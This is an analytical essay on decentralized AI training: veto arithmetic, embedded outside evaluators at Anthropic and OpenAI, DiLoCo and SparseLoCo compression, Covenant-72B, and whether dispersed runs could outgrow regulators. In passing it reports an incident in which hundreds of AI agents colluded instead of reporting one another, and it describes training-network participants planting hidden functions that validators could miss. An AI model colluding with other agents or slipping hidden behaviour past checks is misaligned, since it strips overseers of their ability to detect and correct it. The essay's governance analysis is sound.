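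### Separate copies and shared vetoes

Premise 2 is true of only some ways of spreading control. Suppose a model can do serious harm, and any party that controls it has a 1 percent chance of misusing it. The figure is invented, but the comparison does not depend on its exact value. With a single controller, the risk of misuse is 1 percent.

Now give separate copies to 100 parties, each of which can act alone. Misuse happens unless all 100 refrain, so if their decisions are independent the probability is

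1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent. Alternatively, lock the model so that it runs only if three parties all agree. Misuse then requires three bad decisions at once:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That risk is one in a million. People call both arrangements decentralized, but the first makes the original risk 63 times as large, while the second cuts it by a factor of 10,000.

Advocates of separate copies can fairly reply that the calculation includes the number of misuses but not their severity. A sole controller who turns on the public has no equal opponent, whereas one of 100 holders faces 99 others with the same tool. If each holder has a 1 percent chance of misusing it, 100 holders produce one misuse on average, compared with 0.01 from a sole controller. Separate copies therefore do less expected harm if their average misuse is less than a hundredth as bad as the sole controller's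 would be.

That may well hold for a political takeover, which depends on nobody else being able to resist. It is hard to believe for a pathogen, because the other 99 copies do not stop an infection that has begun to spread. Much of the disagreement between people who fear tyrants and people who fear terrorists is about this ratio.

Separate access can go wrong even if nobody is malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why. It considers a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each makes an imperfect estimate of whether the step would do good. If anyone who thinks it beneficial can go ahead, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the further the most optimistic estimate is likely to be from the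 truth.

Suppose that removing a model's safeguards would do harm, with a true value of −1 on some scale, and that people's estimates of that value follow a bell curve centered on the truth with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the removal beneficial. If five people judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58 percent. Requiring a majority of the five to approve lowers the chance of a mistaken removal to about 3 percent. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which calls for people in this position to hold back from acting alone just enough to cancel the bias toward acting.

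All these figures assume that the parties decide independently, which they often will not. They may use the same faulty software, answer to the same government or earn money from the same model. Suppose that half of each party's 1 percent risk comes from a shared cause that would affect every party at once:

| Who can use the model | Risk if parties are independent | Risk with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
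| One party | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of 100 parties | 63% | 40% |
| Any two of three together | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Three of three together | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

The shared cause makes separate copies somewhat less risky, because the misuses cluster. It also makes the three-way veto about 5,000 times riskier than it appeared. If the parties always acted alike, every arrangement would carry the same 1 percent risk. For a veto, the number of parties matters less than how different they are. Three companies in one country, with the same investors, may offer little more protection than one. The agents in the Hugging Face incident are an extreme case of dependence. OpenAI had put them in separate environments, but most of the activity came from a single model, and hundreds of agents cooperated when they could have reported one another.

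Vetoes also block good decisions. If each of three parties refuses a worthwhile use 10 percent of the time, requiring all three to approve blocks 27 percent of worthwhile uses. Requiring only two approvals blocks about 3 percent and, if the parties are independent, still keeps the risk of misuse very low.

Requiring many parties to agree becomes a disadvantage when the decision is to stop a model. Suppose each party would independently agree to shut down a dangerous system with 90 percent probability. If any one of three can do it alone, shutdown is 99.9 percent likely. If all three must agree, the figure is 73 percent, and if 100 must agree, it is less than one in 30,000. This difficulty is central to what Long calls the no-off problem. A careful design would therefore require many parties to agree before starting a dangerous model but let any one of them stop it. A network that keeps running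 until nearly everyone leaves gives no single party that power.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Premise 3 assumes that the location of chips and weights determines who is in control. INTELLECT-1 has already cast some doubt on that, since a single team could halt its machines even though they were on three continents. Conversely, a data center shared by several governments would give them a shared veto over fully concentrated hardware. In autumn 2026, two companies began a more modest experiment in distributing trust without moving any chips, by letting outside evaluators work on site.

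Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, gives the reasoning in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers all of its systems, and nobody can judge those by testing the model alone.

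On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving access comparable to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

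METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early example, shows how much that exception can cover. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore get an outside judgment and a warning that they cannot check most of the evidence behind it. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is still an improvement because METR does not sell the models.

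OpenAI followed in November with narrower terms. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls them credible partners and is glad the program exists, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

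Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's conditions. The nonprofit has six weeks, starting in early December, to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behavior. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment and says its access is not "employee-like".

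Transluce will see at least one of the company's internal models, but it may not publish results about such models. An internal prototype was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which led to the program, and under these terms Transluce could not tell the public what it found about that prototype. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is part of the organization being assessed.

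Apollo has more time, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

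Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to have permission to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. None of the assessors can read the company's internal chat, where an investigator might find out what staff are worried about. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. EconoTimes reported that Nightingale researchers also think the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

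These arrangements spread knowledge more than control. If the evaluator is honest, a company that wants to hide a danger has to deceive or silence a second party, so concealment is less likely to succeed. This required no new hardware or release of weights. But the published terms give evaluators no power to halt a training run or a launch. Evaluators help with assessment and, once inside the company, with detection, but they leave restriction and stopping to the company or to any government that acts on their reports.

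They are also less independent than the number of organizations suggests, because the company decides who gets access and what they see. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are still no standards for access or reporting and no settled way of paying for the work. A law that guaranteed access would fix part of this, and it would be easier to write for a few identifiable companies than for a network of unknown participants.

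### A public run on one company's machines

Knowledge is shared much more widely with Marin, the 535-billion-parameter model that anybody can watch in training. Evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to secret systems, but Marin has no secrets to protect, so the public can see nearly everything about it. Open Athena provides the code, logs and data recipe, along with copies of the model saved during training. It also published a forecast of the finished model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, based on runs 300 times smaller. Pre-training was due to end on December 1, 2026.

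A public forecast helps overseers because outsiders can see when a model departs from it. The method has a decent record. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that an earlier model with 129 billion parameters came within 1 percent of its forecast. But these forecasts are of prediction error, so a model could match its forecast while picking up a dangerous skill that nobody thought to test.

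None of this openness came from dispersed hardware. Hall describes a lab of ten full-time people who moved their whole training system to Nvidia chips at one cloud provider, CoreWeave, for this run. The public can watch and comment on the run, and the staff or CoreWeave could stop it today. Marin thus delivers most of the transparency that Long hopes for while keeping the ability to shut training down. However, Marin is open by choice, and a company with commercial secrets has strong reasons not to copy it. Its openness also doesn't let the public overrule the staff.

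Long's argument from transparency therefore supports open development, regardless of where the chips are. His argument from shared governance requires a structure that no single party can override, and dispersed hardware is one possible way to build it. Publishing weights instead gives every recipient a separate copy, which protects against a monopolist but gives no one a veto over misuse.

Premise 4 would be easiest to defend for the network Long has in mind, in which no participant could extract a complete copy of the model. Bad actors would get only the access that the other owners allowed them. If the weights can leak, or the project publishes them, whether the premise holds depends on how capable the model is and what a stranger can do with it.

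## How a model is trained over the internet

The network that Long proposes must work over ordinary internet connections before its voting rules matter. These connections are slow, and computers that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data. Since 2023, engineers have found ways to cut this traffic more than a thousandfold. Their methods matter for oversight because most put a complete copy of the weights on every participant's machines, and nearly all still need somebody to coordinate the run.

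### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The usual way to train on many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of examples. It calculates a gradient from that share, a list with one number per weight that shows which way to adjust the weight and how strongly. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same adjustment to every copy. Because the groups average at every step, the copies stay identical, and the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch.

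A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so every step moves the equivalent of a whole model over the network. Epoch AI calculates what this would mean for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps). At 32 bits per number, sending one gradient and receiving the average takes

2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds

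or about eight days. DeepSeek v3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of roughly 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. At eight days each, the training would take about 5,000 years. Participants willing to wait ten minutes per update could train a model of only about 600 million parameters.

Distance is a much smaller obstacle than bandwidth. Nvidia ran the training of a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, half of them in Chicago and half about 1,000 km away in Ashburn, Virginia, and kept more than 96 percent of the speed it had measured at a single site. The software averaged gradients inside each data center first and then between the two, and sent the data in pieces while the chips kept calculating. Tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips, needs such constant traffic that Nvidia advises against using it between sites.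 Otherwise, a company with fast links can spread a run over two cities with hardly any change to the method, but volunteers and startups usually don't have such links.

### Averaging less often

DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, reduces the traffic by letting the copies drift apart for a while. One round works as follows:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights.
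2. Each trains its copy alone for a fixed number of local steps, on its own share of the data.
3. Each subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference is the pseudo-gradient, the net change over all the local steps.
4. The participants average their pseudo-gradients and use the result to update the old weights, which gives everyone the same starting point for the next round.

If step 4 applied the average directly, it would just average everyone's weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' movement into the current one. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, say this greatly improves the model. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, measured the difference on a model with 512 million parameters. Ordinary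 training reached a prediction error of 2.69 (lower is better), DiLoCo with 15 local steps reached 2.76, and DiLoCo without momentum reached 2.87.

Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality. That alone would bring the 5,000 years down to about ten. But the copies learn different things while they train separately, and averaging does not fully reconcile them, so the method works less well as more participants join. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as many FLOP as a single data center to train an equally good model. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which had only a handful of participants, and nobody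 has done a training run with close to 10,000.

### Sending only the largest changes

Participants can also shrink each message. Sarfi and colleagues developed SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest entries of the pseudo-gradient, rounds them coarsely, and keeps a record of everything it left out. In each round, participant r calculates:

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(βeᵣ + Δᵣ))

eᵣ ← βeᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ

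θ ← θ − (α/R) Σ sᵣ

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for the shared weights at the start of the round, and θᵣ for participant r's weights after its local steps.
- Δᵣ is participant r's pseudo-gradient.
- eᵣ is the backlog of changes that participant r has not yet sent. It starts at zero.
- β is the share of the backlog that survives from one round to the next, normally 0.95.
- Top-k keeps the k entries of largest size in each block of weights and sets the others to zero.
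- Q rounds the surviving entries to a few possible values.
- sᵣ is the message that participant r sends.
- R is the number of participants, Σ adds up all their messages, and α sets how far the shared weights move. The arrow means "replace with".

The third line, called error feedback, is why such severe compression works. Suppose a weight needs to change by 0.02 in every round, but only changes above about 0.05 make it into the top k. That weight would never move without the backlog, which grows from 0.02 to 0.039 and then to 0.057, so the change is sent in the third round.

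Covenant-72B, the largest run to use SparseLoCo, kept 64 entries out of each block of 4,096. Each entry took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so the 64 entries took 896 bits. The full block at 32 bits per entry would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as much. In Epoch AI's example, the run's 30 local steps would reduce the 5,000 years to about 170, and this compression would reduce that to a little over a year. Downloading the other participants' messages would add to the time.

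Sarfi and colleagues found almost no loss of quality when they trained a model with 512 million parameters on 10 billion tokens using eight workers. Each total below is the size of a message multiplied by the number of synchronizations.

| Method | Error | Size of a message | Synchronizations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB |
| DiLoCo | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
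| SparseLoCo | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |

Surprisingly, SparseLoCo beat DiLoCo while sending a thirtieth as much data. Sarfi and colleagues think that the backlog substitutes for momentum, since both carry past updates forward, and that dropping small entries may reduce interference between participants. Simply adding the top-k rule to DiLoCo's own momentum made the model much worse.

The advantage shrinks under harder conditions. With 50 local steps, SparseLoCo's best error rose from 2.78 with eight workers to 2.88 with 32, while ordinary training stayed at 2.69. DiLoCo reached 2.93 with 32 workers. On a larger model of 2 billion parameters, with 16 workers, SparseLoCo's gap to ordinary training was only 0.02. This suggests that larger models may tolerate the method better, but 2 billion parameters is tiny compared with a leading model, and nobody has run a controlled comparison at that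 size.

Rounding also has a sharp limit. Douillard and colleagues found that rounding the changes to 4 bits raised the error by only 0.09 percent, but rounding them to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent. SparseLoCo can round to 2 bits without measurable harm but fails at 1 bit. It probably works at 2 bits because error feedback adds the rounding errors back in later rounds.

According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the developers of DiLoCoX, another compressed variant, used it to train a model with 107 billion parameters over links of 1 gigabit per second (Gbps). They trained the model only partially, so the test is better evidence about speed than about the quality of a finished model.

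### Calculating while the data travels

Even a small message causes a delay if every chip has to wait for it. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times. A participant sends one fragment, keeps training, and merges in the group's average for that fragment when it arrives a few steps later. The average is then slightly out of date, but Douillard and colleagues report little effect on quality if the delay is short. Epoch AI estimates that this method, combined with local steps and 4-bit rounding, lowers the bandwidth needed by a factor of 100.

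Streaming DiLoCo still makes every participant wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes that wait. Each group of machines, called a learner, trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central synchronizer. The synchronizer needs a fragment from only one learner to proceed, but it then waits briefly for others. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data.

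In a test that mixed two generations of chips, when the synchronizer waited for all eight learners, the model averaged 54.4 on text benchmarks and 37.6 on image benchmarks, but the chips did useful work only 84 percent of the time. When the synchronizer went ahead after the first report, the chips were always busy, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. A brief grace period brought the scores back up to 55.3 and 37.0 without idling the chips.

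The design also lets a run survive broken hardware. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so a chip failed more than once a minute. With eight learners, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could drop faulty machines and continue. An overseer would therefore no longer interrupt the run by switching off one site, although the owner can still stop it at the synchronizer.

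Decoupled DiLoCo can log which learners took part in each merge and when each received its updates, and engineers can use the log to reproduce a run bit for bit. Google's engineers wanted this for debugging and for testing failures. An inspector with the log, the data and enough chips could perhaps reproduce a declared training run to check that it had gone as the company claimed.

### Splitting the model between machines

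The versions of DiLoCo and SparseLoCo described so far give every participant a complete copy of the model. That can be a drawback, because it requires a lot of memory and lets anyone who joins keep a copy of the weights. In pipeline parallelism, each participant instead holds only a few of the model's layers, which are the successive stages of its calculation, and passes its results to the next machine. The error signal then travels back along the chain so that each machine can adjust its own layers.

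Machines in a pipeline exchange data constantly, but larger models lose relatively less time to communication, because doubling a model's width doubles the data each machine has to send and quadruples the calculation it has to do. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis Research, Long's company, compressed the traffic between layers by up to 100 times. Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, and another with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers.

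Of the methods for spreading out training, pipelines are the most promising for restricting access to a model, because a machine with only a few layers cannot run the whole model. They are the technical basis for Long's hope that no participant could take the model, although a participant with machines at every stage could collect all the pieces. The largest internet runs have not used pipelines for pre-training, however, and every participant in those runs could copy the full weights.

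The machines in a pipeline also depend closely on one another, because the first layers cannot learn until the last have finished. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, a paper from the company Spheroid Labs, tries to remove this dependence by giving each block of layers its own training target. On a small text dataset, blocks trained separately reached an error of 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training.

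Slow connections were a bigger problem. In one simulation, only 42 percent of updates met the deadline, and the error rose from 2.10 to 2.60. A second simulation with a looser deadline let 86 percent through and eliminated almost all of that increase, but training took nearly five times as long as it did without stragglers. Both simulations ran on a single chip with a very small model, so they make the idea plausible but are little evidence of whether it would work on a large network.

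### Many machines practice and few update the weights

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to make its better-scoring attempts more likely, works much better over slow connections than pre-training does. Generating the attempts takes more chip time than adjusting the weights, and it can happen anywhere, because a machine with a recent copy of the model needs to send back only its attempts. A small group of machines then updates the weights.

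Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, in what Epoch AI calls the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run up to late 2025. More than 800 nodes helped train the model, starting from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights.

One drawback of this kind of training is that attempts often come from a version of the model that is two to five updates old, and the training machines have to recalculate parts of them with the current weights. INTELLECT-2 also discarded groups of attempts that offered nothing to learn from, such as groups in which every attempt earned the same score. This wastes some of the contributors' work but gives the scarcer training machines more useful material.

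INTELLECT-2 depended considerably on central developers, because it started from a finished model, QwQ-32B, and needed a core of machines to update it. The need for a finished model offers regulators little reassurance, since QwQ-32B was free to download. Post-training can add a lot of capability with little compute, so distributed training may become a concern there earlier than in pre-training. For INTELLECT-3, its next and larger project, Prime Intellect did the reinforcement learning in a centralized setting.

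### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

INTELLECT-1, the 10-billion-parameter model from late 2024, is now mostly a historical baseline. It used only two of the remedies, 100 local steps per round and rounding to 8 bits. It trained on up to 14 nodes of eight H100 chips each. The machines calculated for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for seven or eight, so they spent roughly 82 percent of their time calculating.

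INTELLECT-1 was weak even for its size. It scored 32.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, from 2023, scored 41.7 percent with about 40 percent more training compute. Epoch AI's overall capability index is more favorable and places INTELLECT-1 level with a model that used similar compute at around the same time. Neither comparison can separate the effect of slow internet connections from differences in data and training recipe.

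In April 2026, Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters under much easier conditions, across four US regions connected by links of 2 to 5 Gbps (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). These links are many times faster than home broadband, but existing connections between data centers can provide that speed without new cables. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization.

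In a separate experiment, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, and conventionally trained models averaged 64.4 percent. The small gap is believable because Google could use the same data and design for both. Another pair of models differed more after identical post-training. The decoupled model scored lower on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8).

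*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training run that is much closer to what advocates of decentralization have in mind. The startup Covenant AI organized the training of a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Anyone could join without permission. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with an average of 16.9 in each round.

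Each round consisted of 20 minutes of calculation followed by about 70 seconds of communication, for a utilization of 94.5 percent. Lidin and colleagues say this assumes that no participant exceeded 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads, but those speeds are hard to reconcile with the other figures. After 146-fold compression, a message for 72 billion weights is still about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 Mbps would take more than two minutes, and downloading 19 others at 500 Mbps would take about ten. Either the limits applied to something smaller than a whole participant, such as one of its eight chips, or the connections were faster. If the limits did apply to each whole participant, utilization would fall below 70 percent. The run would still have been feasible, but reaching 94.5 percent probably required a better connection than a household has.

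Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, slightly above the two centrally trained models of similar size in the comparison:

| Model | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B scored below both comparison models on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a short text. After fine-tuning for chat, it also trailed K2 by 15 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but led it by 7 points on the harder MATH test.

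LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and K2 from 2024, so in March 2026 the network had roughly caught up with centralized models two to three years old, with the advantage of better-filtered web text. Lidin and colleagues attribute most of the differences, including those in the older models' favor, to data and training recipes. The result shows that strangers' machines can produce a competent model of this size. It is much weaker evidence that training this way doesn't reduce quality. The best evidence for that is still Sarfi and colleagues' small controlled experiments, which involved some of the same researchers.

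### What stayed central in Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B was open to anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are built for data centers. That requirement excluded hobbyists with gaming computers. The participants were probably firms or well-funded individuals, whom an investigator could trace through their chip suppliers and electricity accounts. But eight chips alone are far too few to attract attention. The American export rule on remote access starts at the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s.

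Each participant uploaded its messages to its own storage space at Cloudflare, an American cloud company, and downloaded the others' messages from theirs, so participants never connected to one another directly. Cloudflare could have stalled the run by closing these accounts, but the participants could probably have resumed it, because many companies sell similar storage and the software could switch to another provider.

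Gauntlet, the system that determines which contributions count, is a more important point of control. In each round, a validator samples the submitted messages and tests each one by applying it to the model and checking whether the prediction error falls on a small batch of text. The validator also assigns each participant specific data to train on. If a message reduces the error more on other text than on the assigned text, the sender probably copied someone else's work and receives a negative score. The validator combines these results with each participant's record from earlier rounds and quick checks on everyone, then selects at most 20 contributions for the network to merge.

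Anyone could join without approval, but the validator chose whose work affected the model. An average of 24.4 participants submitted work in each round, and the validator left out almost a third of them. The surplus was deliberate, so that the system could replace anyone who dropped out. Gauntlet ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power, and the scores affected those rewards.

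The validator gives overseers a possible point of control, because whoever operates it can exclude a participant and could halt the official run by selecting nobody. But Gauntlet tests whether a message improves predictions, and a message that does so may also bring a dangerous skill. It could also miss a hidden function that a participant planted, if the function stayed inactive on the sampled text. The system scales down unusually large messages so that no single participant dominates, which makes such sabotage harder but does not rule it out.

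Covenant AI's team controlled the rest, including the data, the design and the number of local steps. When fewer participants turned up than planned, it extended the schedule, and when progress slowed late in the run, it lowered α from 1 to 0.65. It also did the final chat fine-tuning itself, outside the network. A regulator would therefore have had people to question who could explain the run in detail.

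An order to the team or to the validator's operator could have ended the official run, but a few participants with enough chips could still have appointed a new validator and continued training from their last copy of the weights. Every participant had to hold the current weights to contribute, and Covenant AI published intermediate and final versions under a license that lets anyone use and alter them.

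### What each run decentralized

The runs with the fastest links were also the least decentralized in any sense that affects control:

| Run | Hardware | Who could take part | Who could halt the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 340 billion parameters | Two data centers | One company | Nvidia |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 12 billion | Four US regions | One company | Google |
| INTELLECT-1 | Three continents | Selected sponsors | Prime Intellect |
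| INTELLECT-2 | More than 800 nodes | Many contributors | Whoever ran the training machines |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 contributors per round | Anyone with eight B200s | The validator's operator, until participants chose another |

The first two used multi-site training and spread out only the hardware. INTELLECT-1 also spread out ownership of the hardware, while one team directed the training. INTELLECT-2 spread out the work of generating attempts, but not the work of updating the weights.

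Covenant-72B went furthest in decentralizing training, because it let strangers participate and hold the weights throughout. But it was more centralized than INTELLECT-1 in one respect, because Covenant AI did not know its participants and needed a gatekeeper to judge their work in every round. INTELLECT-1's machines merged everyone's updates without such a check, which was possible because Prime Intellect knew its sponsors.

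## How large dispersed training can grow, and whether regulators would see it

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute at which the EU's systemic-risk duties begin, so it is weak evidence against the critics' premise that compute on a dangerous scale is concentrated in a few visible places. To disprove that premise, a dispersed run would have to be much larger and also escape notice. Larger runs are harder to hide, because the easiest way to gather thousands of chips from strangers is to advertise for them.

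### A thousandfold gap

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what the largest centralized runs used. But the internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about fivefold a year.

If both rates continued, internet training would gain on the frontier by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 every year. The time in years needed to close a gap of size G is then

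t = ln(G) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5)

For a gap of 1,000, this gives 6.91 ÷ 1.39, or about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half. The difference is within the uncertainty in the growth rates, since Epoch AI's range of four- to sixfold growth for the frontier by itself moves the result between 4.3 and 5.7 years. Under both estimates, the lines would cross around the end of 2030 or in the first half of 2031.

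Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, hardly changed the gap. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a thousand times Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10²³. Grok 4 was still the largest run on Epoch AI's list in September 2026, but it is probably not the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes in a footnote that data on closed models have been limited since early 2025. If the frontier has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs of December 2026 use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be about 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B, a gap that would take 6.6 years to close.

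There is also little sign that internet training runs have kept growing at their old pace. Covenant-72B falls inside the range that Epoch AI had reported three months earlier. If growth had continued at 20-fold a year, somebody should have finished a run about nine times as large as Covenant-72B by December 2026. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described one candidate in April, a trillion-parameter model planned for the same network. If that model used all its parameters on every token and trained on as much text as Covenant-72B, it would take 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to return to the earlier trend. No public report shows that the run has finished.

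Open Athena planned its Marin run, on donated chips, to be about five times the size of Covenant-72B. For now, an open project seems able to train at a larger scale with one rich donor than with seventy unconnected contributors.

### Why the growth may slow

Slow connections are probably not what will hold the networks back. Epoch AI took INTELLECT-1, which used only simple compression, and calculated what newer methods would add. Rounding to half as many bits and sending only a quarter of the entries would let the same connections handle a model eight times as large. A larger model also needs proportionally more data, so its training compute grows with the square of its size, in this case by a factor of 64. Sending data while the chips keep working would allow another doubling in size, which is worth a further factor of four:

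6 × 10²² × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the European threshold. Nobody has tried all these methods together at that scale, and averaging many participants' work would waste some compute. In Epoch AI's rough extrapolation, a network of 10,000 participants would need six times the FLOP, in which case catching up would take another 1.3 years. Epoch AI expects engineers to manage the other two difficulties, unreliable machines and untrustworthy participants.

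Obtaining enough chips is a harder problem. The 600,000-fold growth implies that the projects of 2020 used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about 40 minutes. A project that small can grow many times over by adding a few dozen machines, but growing a large project by the same factor requires a noticeable share of the world's hardware.

Epoch AI estimated that Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, had a three-hundredth of the throughput of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Fairwater had the computing power of about 370,000 H100s in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's data center tracker, so the network had the equivalent of about 1,200. If it grew 20-fold a year for four years, it would have the equivalent of nearly 200 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million. Even if that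 stock tripled every year over the same period, the network would need about 15 percent of it. Tripling may be generous, because Epoch AI finds that new capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The forecast is very sensitive to such a slowdown. If internet runs grew tenfold a year instead of 20-fold, they would take ten years to close a thousandfold gap, and at fivefold a year they would never close it.

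Growth at the frontier could also slow, which would make it easier for dispersed training to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI expects this to become impossible within a few years. For example, if the two had a fifth of the world's AI compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would use about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. But by then they would have taken many of the chips that a dispersed network might have borrowed, so the shortage would probably slow both the frontier and the network.

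### Folding@home, Bitcoin and idle chips

We can also judge how far the networks can grow by how much hardware people have pooled before, or could pool now. Epoch AI uses three comparisons. The figures for Folding@home and Bitcoin are Epoch's, and the last row is a calculation of the computing power that one percent of the world's operating AI chips could provide at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Comparison | Size | Training compute in about 100 days |
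|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Bitcoin's mining hardware, if it were AI chips | $30 billion | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| One percent of operating AI chips | 160,000 H100 equivalents | 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The Folding@home total is comparable to the computation used to train GPT-4 or Llama 3, but it assumes that every operation would have gone into training, which could not have happened. Long reports that about 1.4 million of the more than 2 million devices were ordinary processors, which are slower than graphics chips at this kind of arithmetic. Protein simulations also split into pieces that home computers can process independently, whereas machines training a model must keep exchanging updates. At 40 percent efficiency, the total falls to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the European threshold. With Long's lower figure for the peak, it would be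 about half that.

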